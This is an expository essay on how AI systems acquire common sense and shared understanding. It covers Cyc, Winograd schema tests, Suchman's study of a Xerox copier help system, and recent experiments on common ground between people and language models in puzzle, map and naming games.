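When police cars drive slowly across several lanes to hold back traffic, most drivers understand that they should stay behind, even without a sign and even if they have never seen this before. A driverless car that had learned only from ordinary traffic might treat the police cars as slow vehicles and try to pass them.

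Engineers could presumably teach such a car to stay behind the police, but this wouldn't show that the car could work out the next unfamiliar situation for itself. Lowney makes a similar point about a program that can't recognise when someone has misspelled a word on purpose. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but it was the programmer who understood why the misspelling was acceptable.

A good safety record can't settle this question, because a car can avoid hurting anyone without understanding what other people want it to do. It may brake early, watch in every direction and never get tired. Other drivers may also make allowances for it, as a helpful listener does for a poor description. To test the weaker prediction, researchers could put a car trained in one country into another country's traffic without further training, and compare how quickly it and a visiting driver adjust.

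### What Collins thinks of language models

Language models are a more direct test of Collins's argument, because he considers language the clearest case of collective knowledge. In *Artifictional intelligence*, a BCS interview about his 2018 book on AI, he argued that human intelligence is essentially collective, so engineers who try to reproduce the brain are looking in the wrong place.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) later acknowledged "startling improvements in language handling" and accepted that models might keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. This weakens one of his main reasons for thinking that machines would fall behind. But he doesn't regard learning from the internet as a substitute for growing up in a society. He pointed out that ChatGPT had no moral compass and would make things up as fluently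 as it gave facts.

The fact that models make things up is weak evidence for this view. A model may guess because its developers rewarded it for giving an answer, and they could reward it for admitting ignorance without having it take part in social life. People who grew up in a society also make things up.

The laser study suggests a better argument, that a language model can't learn from published text what the text leaves out. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge, much of it by talking to each other. The papers on the TEA laser didn't mention the banister rail, so a model trained on all of them would have lacked that information, as did the physicists who had read them. Like the physicists, a model could use the information if somebody supplied it. The argument doesn't show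 that a model couldn't learn it from a conversation or from trying the experiment.

*More problems of large language models* (2026), which continues this line of research, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds. Three concern *reflexivity*, roughly the ability to reflect on what one is doing. Four concern how the models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The paper traces them all to one main cause, related to where the models get their information. However, a list of failures can't show which ones are permanent.

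Lowney agrees with Collins that computers can't yet do everything that people do with collective knowledge, but thinks they may eventually be able to. Collins has said he would change his mind if a machine passed a demanding version of the *Turing test*, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

Collins once passed a similar test. *Faking versus making* describes how he and a physicist each answered half a dozen emailed questions about gravitational waves without looking anything up. All but one of the judges, who were also physicists, took Collins for the physicist. He had learned to discuss the subject during his fieldwork, and calls this ability *interactional expertise*, as opposed to the *contributory expertise* of people who can do the work. A machine that passed his test would show that it could talk like a member of society, but not that it could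 tell how much grease to put on the thread.

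## Cyc, the attempt to write common sense down for a computer

The physicists could have written down most of what their articles left out. Perhaps someone with enough patience could do the same for everyday knowledge. In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students try this with a few lines of conversation.

*Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes how students wrote what people had said on the left side of a sheet, and what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about on the right. One student reported telling his wife that Dana had put a penny in a parking meter "without being picked up". She asked, "Did you take him to the record store?" To follow this, a reader has to know that Dana is their four-year-old son and had always been too short to reach the meter before. The reader also has to work out that father and son parked somewhere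 on the way home from nursery school, and that the wife already knew about a stop at the record store.

Garfinkel then asked the students for more accurate and more distinct explanations, but whatever they added needed explaining too. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. He thought it was hard because each explanation created new things to explain, not just because there was so much to write.

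In another exercise, 23 students asked friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks. When one woman mentioned a flat tyre and was asked what she meant, she answered angrily that "a flat tire is a flat tire". People expect others to understand them without such questions, and they get annoyed when someone won't.

Garfinkel concluded that understanding a conversation is unlike looking up "precoded entries on a memory drum". Listeners often wait for the next remark to find out what the last one meant. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write such entries for a computer.

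### A million facts that nobody mentions

Lenat called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". According to Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, the first plan was to enter the contents of 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them. Lenat expected this to take ten years.

The background knowledge soon became the main business. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some examples of what his team typed in:

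- People have to be awake to eat.
- Nobody can remember something that hasn't happened yet.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

No encyclopedia contains such facts, because stating them would confuse or insult readers. Lenat thought a computer couldn't learn them by reading, because it would already need them to understand the text. He planned to "prime the pump" by entering about a million assertions by hand, so that from the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to read and learn largely by itself. He wrote that he had seen little chance of success but no alternative.

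To find out what Cyc was missing, the team looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer had assumed the reader already knew something. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers understand "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they understand it to mean the barn's. So the team needed to give Cyc the facts that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns don't have heads.

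An employee would then try to make each fact as general as possible. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads". The employee would also add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life, and doesn't share it with another animal. General rules saved a lot of work. Stating separately that a moose isn't a mouse, and doing the same for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead used biologists' existing classification and added one rule, that two kinds are separate unless one is a subtype of the other.

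### One fact in words and in logic

Cyc can't use the sentence "People love their children" as it stands. In the logical notation that Lenat and Marcus use to explain the system, it becomes:

`(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "it follows that". So for every *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and the parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

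Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? With this rule and five others, a program can argue as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
2. People who see something happen know who is doing it and what they are doing, so this person knows that the girl has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
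4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

The program actually works backwards. It assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction.

Each of the six rules is only usually true. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time, and Cyc often built arguments of a hundred steps. Lenat didn't want his staff to make up such percentages, because nobody knows the real ones and small differences between invented numbers would end up deciding the answers. Instead, Cyc collected arguments for and against a conclusion and preferred the more specific ones. For example, teachers mostly sit down at work but gym teachers don't, so Cyc would use the rule about gym teachers when reasoning about one.

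### Keeping the assertions from contradicting each other

The statement "You can see people's noses but not their hearts" is false in an operating theatre, where a heart may be visible, and in a dark cellar, where noses aren't. Early on, Cyc's developers put all their assertions into one pool and had to word each so that it held almost everywhere. Later they sorted the assertions into *contexts*, which they also call *microtheories*. A context is a set of assertions together with the assumptions they share.

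The rule about noses belongs to a context that assumes, among other things, that there is enough light. The cellar is a different context, which contains the assertion that people can't see anything. Cyc can apply the rule in the cellar, but it has to state any assumption that the two contexts don't share, so the rule becomes that people can see noses *if there is enough light*. There isn't enough light in the cellar, so the two assertions don't conflict. Separate contexts also meant that Cyc could name several Jedi in *Star Wars* and answer that there are none in the real world.

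By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts for things like time periods, places, professions and the beliefs of particular groups. These contexts made its assertions shorter, since a rule in the context for 2023 doesn't have to mention the year.

Someone still has to choose the right context. Lenat recognised that some contexts are very brief, such as the single moment in a conversation when "it" and "now" have a definite meaning. Nobody can prepare an entry for that moment in advance. Garfinkel's students got stuck at this point, and a larger collection of general facts wouldn't have helped them much.

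### What Cyc was good for

In 1995 Lenat reported a working prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as records of employees hired before they were born. He also expected Cyc to catch typing errors that an ordinary spelling checker accepts. For example, if a sentence describes someone resting his bare toes on a warm wooden "sock", the writer probably meant "dock".

Later customers had more specialised problems. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those who sought Cyc's help, with tasks such as forestalling terrorism and detecting insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider trading. The system found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other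 years earlier, and it applied a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

In a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between mutations and diseases, but many of the links were accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis. That chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

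Cyc's approach had an advantage here because a doctor could inspect every step and see where each fact came from. But these jobs lacked much of what makes everyday understanding hard. Each problem was well defined, and Cyc's staff interviewed experts and read the customer's documents before they started.

### Why critics called it a failure

By 2023, Cyc had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, and it contained tens of millions of assertions written by hand. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu reports that it had accumulated 30 million rules at a cost of 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence.

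Lenat's estimate of the number of rules Cyc needed rose from one million to two and then to four. When WIRED asked him why in the interview *CYC-O*, he said, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He expected to add another 20 to 40 million items over the next decade.

Cyc also did not begin to learn mostly by itself. If it had, the human work per assertion should have dropped sharply. In 1995, Lenat reported about a million assertions for 100 person-years of work, or roughly 12 minutes each at 2,000 working hours a year. The later totals of 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years give an average of 8 minutes. The comparison is rough because the later labour included programming and work for customers, but Lenat and Marcus confirm that in 2023 people were checking each assertion by hand before it went in.

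Davis, a computer scientist who had spent years working on common sense in AI, wrote that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He quoted a colleague, Pedro Domingos, who called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis's main evidence was that researchers who needed a source of everyday knowledge used almost anything else, including Wikipedia. Cyc was hard for newcomers to use, and its developers had published surprisingly few examples of what it could do.

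Davis didn't think anyone outside the company could say how good Cyc was. Nearly all of its assertions were presumably true, because people had checked them. The important question was how much common sense was missing, and nobody has a complete list to compare Cyc with. Customers had kept paying for 30 years, so they must have been reasonably satisfied, but Davis couldn't tell what that meant without knowing how they used Cyc. They may have been paying for a good database expert rather than for common sense.

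Speed was a further difficulty, because reasoning is extremely slow in a logic that can express nearly anything people say. The team therefore used more than 1,100 specialised programs, each fast at one type of problem, and kept a general one as a last resort. Lenat later admitted that the general program had failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row. The team turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

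Others judged the project more kindly. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as its ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus as saying after Lenat's death, "He never completely succeeded. But he showed us at least part of the way."

### Lenat's defence

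In 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, Lenat and Marcus argued that language models learn to produce plausible text, which isn't always correct. When they questioned ChatGPT, it wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

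They thought a program that learns from text would miss the most obvious facts because people rarely write them down. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, for example, because everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Cyc contained such facts or could derive them, and it could show its reasoning.

They conceded that Cyc was often too slow, that its knowledge was often not broad enough, and that ChatGPT was much better at conversation, so they proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's output and generate billions of commonplace statements for it to train on, and the model could help translate English into logic. Lenat's team used GPT-3, an earlier model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result looked impressive at first, but it had mistakenly made the date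 the thing that touched the object.

It is still reasonable to demand reasoning that people can inspect, but the argument about cats now looks weak. Current models easily answer the questions about Romeo and Putin, and they didn't get the answers from Cyc. Lenat and Marcus were right that people rarely state the obvious, but people write a great deal that makes sense only if those obvious things are true. For example, they write about cats with asthma, the danger of plastic bags to pets, and the pet oxygen masks that firefighters carry. A program that learns to predict such texts can learn that cats breathe, and that people know it, even if that sentence never appears in them.

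### A test made from one pronoun

Models learn this by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with what the writer wrote, and adjusting their connections to do slightly better next time. They repeat the process over an enormous amount of text. No one chooses the facts or decides which context they belong to.

Small changes in wording could easily cause errors in early systems that relied on word statistics. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, gave Google Translate the sentence "The electrician is working", and it correctly chose a German word for doing a job. When they described him as the electrician "who came to fix the telephone", it chose a word for functioning properly, as a machine does. The program relied on the words next to "working" because it didn't know what electricians are.

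To test whether a program could do better, Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a collection of *Winograd schemas* in 2012. These are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. They are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who came up with this pair:

- The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
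- The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

Grammatically, "they" could be the council or the demonstrators in both. A reader can settle it like this:

1. "Because" introduces a reason for the refusal, and the council is the one refusing.
2. People who fear something try to prevent it, and a council can prevent a demonstration by refusing a permit. If the *council* feared violence, that explains the refusal.
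3. If the *demonstrators* feared violence, they might stay at home, but it is less clear why the council would refuse them.
4. So in the first sentence, "they" is the council.
5. With "advocated", it is the other way round. A council has good reason to refuse people who call for violence, whereas a council that called for violence itself would have little reason to stop them.

This conclusion is plausible but not certain, since a nervous group of demonstrators might have asked the council to refuse. The pair is a useful test because a program that always picks "the demonstrators", perhaps because the word often appears near "violence", gets only half of it right.

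A language model can take the test without any rules about councils. The experimenter puts each candidate in place of "they" and compares two probabilities:

P("feared violence" | "… because the council") and P("feared violence" | "… because the demonstrators")

The candidate that makes the ending more probable is the model's answer.

At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of similar pronoun problems right. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, got about 71% of a standard set of Winograd schemas right. That same year, models with extra training on such problems passed 90%. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 get nearly all of them right, and their developers have mostly stopped reporting the scores.

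The best models now also match people on simple tests of implied meaning. Laura Ruis and colleagues gave models exchanges in which, for example, someone who is asked whether he left fingerprints replies that he wore gloves. The model had to decide whether the reply meant yes or no, an inference of a kind that children take years to make reliably. People got about 86% right. Models that had only learned to predict text did little better than guessing, but those also trained on examples of people's instructions and good responses did much better. In 2023 GPT-4 matched people when the researchers had it reason before answering.

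### Understanding, or familiarity with the test?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt the earlier scores. The schemas and their answers had been online for years, so models may have trained on them, and some pairs contain accidental clues. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right. Scored this way, popular models of the time did no better than chance without extra training, so much of their apparent common sense had come from weaknesses in the test.

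Testing a model on new problems can help show whether it has memorised the answers to old ones. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems from which they had tried to remove clues that give away the answer. People got 94% right and the best model 79%, well below what models were then achieving on the original Winograd schemas. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached about 88%, but WinoGrande was public by then, so GPT-4 may have seen the problems before.

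Everyday use is stronger evidence than test scores that models have a great deal of usable common sense. People constantly give them unpublished letters, complaints and meeting notes, full of pronouns and half-stated reasons. The models could hardly summarise these correctly if they had only memorised a few hundred sentences about councils.

Even a perfect test of this kind couldn't settle whether this amounts to *shared* understanding. Somebody has chosen the right answer beforehand, and most English speakers would agree with it, so a high score shows that a model can use what people in general take for granted, but not that it has common ground with a particular person. A model could easily work out that Dana's father had parked the car, but it couldn't know from the conversation alone that the wife had already heard about the record store. If it guessed right, neither she nor her husband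 would have any reason to rely on that guess the next time.

Lenat was wrong about how machines would get their common sense. Other engineers got models to learn from examples much of what his staff couldn't finish listing in forty years, as they did with driving. But Lenat had foreseen a problem that would remain. In 1995 he imagined someone asking a computer, "What is Flight 803's destination?" The question could be about the usual route or about today's plane, which has just been diverted to Chicago, and the right answer could be a runway, an airport, a city or a country. A controller bringing the plane in needs the runway, while a man collecting his mother needs to know which airport to drive to. However much a model has learned about aviation, it still has to find out who is asking before it can choose the right answer.

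## Helpers that cannot see what the user sees, from photocopiers to AI models

Shortly before Lenat began Cyc, engineers at Xerox took on a much narrower problem. Customers had complained that one of the company's large photocopiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. So the engineers built an *expert help system*, a computer attached to the copier that guided users through each job. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the idea was that if users couldn't understand the machine, engineers could design it to understand them. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983), a set of slides about what seems to be the same system, lists three things it should do: get a description of the task from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the work.

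Such a system has to work out what its user is trying to do, though it needs hardly any of the general knowledge that Cyc's staff typed in.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how well this worked. She had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use the copier without the help system. They were visibly confused, but so was she, and she decided she needed recordings. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report that became a book in 1987, describes what happened when she filmed first-time users of the help system. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people doing a job together tell each other what they think is going on.

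### How the copier chose its instructions

Users began by describing the job on a screen, for example by answering whether the original was bound. The program then selected a plan, which was a series of steps with conditions attached. Each display of instructions ended with an action that the machine could detect, such as closing a cover. To find the next instruction, the program worked backwards:

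1. It checked whether the last step, printing, was complete.
2. If not, it checked the conditions for that step, such as whether the cover was closed.
3. If a condition wasn't met, it went back to the step that would meet it and displayed the instructions for that step.

This could look like understanding. When two users found that their original was too big for the paper and changed the job to a reduced copy, the machine skipped the instructions for opening the copier and placing the document, as a human helper would have. But it had detected only that the cover was closed. It had no record of what they had done before and couldn't tell whether there was a document on the glass.

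### One page or the whole document

Suchman wrote out each session in four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, such as reading aloud, pointing and asking each other questions. The second held the few actions it could detect, the third what the machine then displayed or did, and the fourth the designers' reason for that response. Only the information in the two middle columns was available to both the users and the machine.

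In one session, two users wanted four copies of a document made up of three loose pages. On older copiers, people had to copy such a document one page at a time. This copier had a feeder that took all the pages at once, and its display showed an instruction to load them all. The two users seem not to have read it, probably because they thought they knew what to do.

| What the users said and did | What the machine detected | What the machine did | The designers' reason |
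|---|---|---|---|
| Put in the first page, planning to copy the others afterwards | A document in the feeder | Displayed the Start button | The document is loaded |
| Found the button on the screen and pressed it | Start | Made four copies and announced that they were ready | The job is complete |
| Asked, "So it made four of the first?" | Nothing | Displayed an instruction to remove the original | The user should clear the feeder |
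| Took out the first page | An empty feeder | Displayed an instruction to remove the copies | The user should clear the output tray |
| Put in the second page | A document in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the original again | The feeder isn't clear |
| Explained that they had moved the original and put in the next page | Nothing | Nothing | The feeder still isn't clear |

The users and the machine were now waiting for each other. The trouble began in the first row, where the sensor registered the same thing for one page as for a whole document. After that, everything the machine displayed made sense under either interpretation, so the users had no reason to suspect a mistake. Anyone who knew the copier would have understood the problem on hearing the question about "four of the first", but the machine had no microphone to pick it up.

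Suchman also described the opposite mistake. A pair who had asked for five copies of a bound document got one and thought something had gone wrong. In fact, the copier needed a loose copy of each page before it could make the five. They were doing everything right, but the machine couldn't detect that they were worried, so it didn't reassure them.

Such mistakes were harder for users to notice because they treated the machine as a partner in conversation. They took a new instruction as a sign that they had done the last step correctly, as they would a fitting reply from a person. Several pairs closed the whole top of the copier instead of a small cover inside it. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so it repeated the instruction to open the top. One pair thought this was the next step and concluded that they must have closed the right thing.

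People can make sense of almost any reply in this way. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, which Suchman discusses, students put personal problems to a "counsellor" in another room who could answer only yes or no. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more or had some deeper reason.

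Suchman didn't count how often such breakdowns happened, so we can't tell from her study how bad the help system was. She also accepted that engineers could test for some of them, for example by checking that the feeder held more than one page. But many people do want to copy a single page. To tell them apart from the pair in the table, the machine would have to see the other two pages, hear the users talking, or ask.

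### Do people follow plans?

Suchman blamed the breakdowns on a theory that the designers shared with most AI researchers of the time. On this theory, people act by carrying out plans, so a machine can understand a person by recognising which plan she is following.

She compared a plan to a map. A map leaves out most of the terrain, and travellers can use it only because they can also look around them. The instruction to load the originals also leaves out most of what a user has to do, including deciding what counts as an original. People use plans to prepare for an action and to explain it afterwards, but in her view a plan doesn't determine what they do in between. She contrasted a European navigator, who charts a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. The Trukese navigator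 can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. She thought people always act basically as he does, even when they have a plan.

In *Situated Action* (1993), the psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defended planning against an example from the 1987 book. In the example, a canoeist plans a route through rapids but abandons the plan once she is in them and relies on her skills. Vera and Simon replied that anyone who is likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They added that stunt performers often say 99% of their work is planning.

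Their more important point was that a plan can be a strategy that makes each action depend on what is happening at the time, such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", rather than a fixed series of actions. A good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off the route. They agreed that planning without feedback doesn't work, but thought that acting on feedback alone was just as hopeless for complex tasks.

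The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Vera and Simon admitted in a footnote that Suchman had accepted that plans have some influence on how an action starts, although they found her position contradictory. The copier already had the kind of flexible plan they recommended, since it selected each instruction based on the machine's state. The copier still failed because that state didn't include what the users were trying to do. Better plans would help only if the designers could foresee which facts would matter and give the machine a way to detect them. Cyc's staff had the same difficulty when they tried to prepare contexts in advance.

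(The wider dispute was about whether people think by manipulating symbols, as Vera and Simon believed. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that what happens in the brain is not similar in kind to the symbols that people write down. A photocopier can't settle that question.)

### Solving a puzzle with and without a shared view

Human helpers can often manage without seeing what the other person is doing by talking more. Suchman cites a study in which instructors explained to an apprentice how to assemble a toy water pump. Those who could see the apprentice gave short descriptions and watched what he did. Those on the telephone relied on what he said, for example when he repeated an instruction back. In more recent experiments, pairs solving a puzzle together also confirmed more, described things in more detail and asked more questions when one could no longer see the other's work.

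*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a person and an AI model do the same. The director saw a pattern made of four pieces. The matcher had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the director's typed messages. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same four pieces in different arrangements.

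Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that can take images as input. Half were directors and half were matchers. In half of the pairs, the director received a picture of the matcher's board whenever the matcher reported making a move. In the other pairs, the director never saw the board.

Pairs with a shared view more often recreated the pattern exactly (p < 0.001). Neither group improved over the four puzzles, although the pieces stayed the same. Both partners had to agree that a puzzle was finished, so pairs without a shared view more often wrongly agreed that they had solved it.

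Poelitz and her colleagues had expected pairs without a shared view to write more, but they found no significant difference in the number of words. When a person was directing the model, both the person and the model made significantly fewer clarification requests and corrections without the shared view, and mostly accepted what the other had written.

This is partly because a director who can't see the board doesn't know when a piece is in the wrong place, and so can't correct it. People who couldn't see the board also tended to write more precisely. After the model mentioned the pieces' identification numbers, some people began to use them, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". Such instructions leave less to ask about. But these pairs still made more mistakes, so the added precision evidently wasn't enough to make up for the missing view.

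In the messages, the model also misses chances to check. One person placing pieces for a model that couldn't see the board asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece, when it could have asked what was on the board.

The model also failed to use what it had been told. In one game with a shared view, a person asked it to place a piece with horizontal lines and then had to tell it to turn the piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person had to repeat the correction for the same piece.

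Poelitz and colleagues had only ten people for each combination of role and view. They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to sort the messages into types such as clarifications and corrections. They didn't have pairs of people do the same puzzles in the same typed chat, so their comparison with people relies on older experiments. Two strangers typing to each other might also check their understanding less often than two people talking. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models, which may ask more questions.

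### Two maps and a parked van

These pairs did worse when one partner lacked information. Researchers can show a model both sides of a conversation to see what it does when it has the information.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) used 128 recorded conversations from the HCRC Map Task collection. In each conversation, one person describes a route on a map and the other draws it on a similar but deliberately different map. In one pair, the first map shows two parked vans and the second shows only one. When the first person mentions "the parked van", he means the upper one, but his partner thinks of the lower one because it is the only one on her map.

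An earlier project had recorded which landmark each person had in mind for each of 13,077 such expressions. The two people had the same landmark in mind in 72% of cases, the listener hadn't yet settled on one in 26%, and the two had different landmarks in mind in 2% (239 cases). Li and his colleagues gave vision-language models, which are language models that also take images, the conversation up to and a little beyond each expression. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the two people understood the expression the same way.

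The table shows how often the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right.

| What the model got besides the conversation | Same landmark | Not yet settled | Different landmarks | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 69% | 47% | 61% |
| Both maps | 82% | 52% | 46% | 74% |
| Only the map of the person giving directions | 88% | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| Only the map of the person following them | 87% | 42% | 26% | 74% |
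| A written description of how the maps differ | 81% | 54% | 37% | 73% |
| Two blank images | 22% | 91% | 87% | 41% |

Giving the model the maps raised its overall score but made it worse at detecting when the two people had not reached an understanding. Li and colleagues conclude that it treated a landmark both people *could* be talking about as one they had agreed on. A written description had much the same effect as the maps, so the cause was the information about the landmarks rather than the images themselves.

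The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered yes would have scored 72%. The claim that the model overestimates common ground fits its results with one map better than its results with both. With only one map, it said yes too often, in 79% of cases. With both maps, it said yes in 73% of cases, close to the true share, and was wrong about as often when it said yes (about 1,750 times) as when it said no (about 1,680 times). Its main fault with both maps was that it couldn't tell which expressions the two people had understood in the same way.

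Other models behaved differently. Maps made four of the five models say yes more often and one say it less often. Two of those four still said yes in well under half of the cases, so they underestimated common ground, and they were also worse at reading the maps. All five models were fairly small, and Li and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

### What cameras and screen access can supply

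Much of the photocopier's trouble came from missing information. Suchman could tell from the videotapes what the users were trying to do, mainly by listening to them and watching their hands. A camera and a microphone could give a current AI model the same evidence, and a model that can interpret a complaint or a set of meeting notes could probably work out what "So it made four of the first?" meant. When people need help with software, access to their screen can provide similar evidence.

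The puzzle experiment supports this, since the shared view clearly helped. But a shared view helps most with visible mistakes, such as a wrong piece on the board. A misunderstanding about the parked van can't be seen until the two routes diverge, and until then both people may think they understand each other. To notice it earlier, an observer has to compare the maps and follow what each person has confirmed. The main model in the map study had all the information it needed to do this, yet it missed more than half of the misunderstandings. It did even worse when given a description of how the maps differed. So at least for these models, more information would not be enough.

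Nobody knows yet how much of the problem comes from each cause. The three studies used very different machines, and the map study didn't let the models ask questions. To separate the two causes, researchers could have the same people work with weaker and stronger models, with and without a shared view. If the stronger models solved as many puzzles without the view as with it, that would mean they were getting the missing information by asking for it.

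A camera also gives information to only one side. People who share their screen with an AI model are in a similar position to the directors in the naming game whose new partner had watched on a monitor. They know the model receives the picture, but they don't know which parts it has taken in unless its replies or actions show them.

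## The shape-naming game with an AI model as partner

In the naming game, the director and the matcher can both see the items, so a model playing it, unlike the photocopier, can see what its partner sees. It only has to agree with its partner on what to call things. People do this within minutes, as when two strangers form the conceptual pact "the ice skater". Early in 2026, two research teams each published an experiment that had two people, two copies of the same model, or a person and a model play the game together. Mixed pairs did badly in both experiments. The teams disagreed about whether two copies of a model can learn to understand each other.

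### Twelve baskets in the right order

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets. ("LVLMs" are large vision-language models.) Some baskets looked like a rabbit or a cat, while others were plain wicker and differed only in details such as the band below the rim. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order. The matcher saw the same 12 mixed with six others, and had to pick out those 12 and put them in the director's order. They could type to each other as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and saw its score after each round.

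The model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released at the end of 2025. The researchers turned off its ability to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, so that it would reply about as fast as a person. The human players knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
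| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5 points |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15 points |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change |

Human pairs got over 90% right by the last round, and they used about 75 fewer words with each round. One pair was calling a basket "scary rodent" by the third round. The accuracy of the two copies of GPT-5.2 fell to 77%. They started with about three times as many words as the human pairs, nearly 1,400 per round, and never used fewer in later rounds. Human matchers typically answered "done" or "got it". An AI matcher would repeat the whole description, saying, for example, that it had placed the "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", and often asked for confirmation.

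Part of the drop in accuracy came from the AI director sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which has little to do with names. A matcher who understood the description perfectly would then put the right basket in the wrong place, so the score partly measures whether the model can keep track of the order. In one game, a person pointed out that she had already placed the basket the model was describing. The model answered "Got it" and told her that the basket was correct for the current position too, which led to another mistake.

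This doesn't explain why the same AI director did so much worse with people than with a copy of itself. With human matchers, it also used more and more new words in its descriptions, although the baskets hadn't changed. One possible reason is that an AI matcher repeats each description, while a person might only type "done". The repetition puts the old wording in the record of the conversation twice, which may make it easier for the model to reproduce.

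Pairs in which a person directed an AI model used more words than any other kind of pair. In one game, the person adopted the model's detail about a rabbit basket and wrote "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model confirmed this but added the red eyes from an earlier round. People rated an AI partner's ability to adapt at about 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for a human partner.

### Ten tangrams and fifty turns

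Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, returned to the tangram figures of the original game. They had 109 students play with each other or with GPT-5, a model from 2025, and paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself. On each turn, the director described one of ten figures in a single message, and the matcher tried to pick it out. Both players then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. After 50 turns, each figure had come up five times.

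| Pair | Right, first ten turns | Right, last ten turns | Words per description, last ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

Human pairs started with 20 words per description, and the two copies of GPT-5 started with 58. The models became almost perfect at the game, but their descriptions did not get noticeably shorter.

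Jones and his colleagues point out that the models understood each other poorly at first. If two copies saw every figure the same way, they should have done well from the start. The researchers conclude that the models built real conventions during the game.

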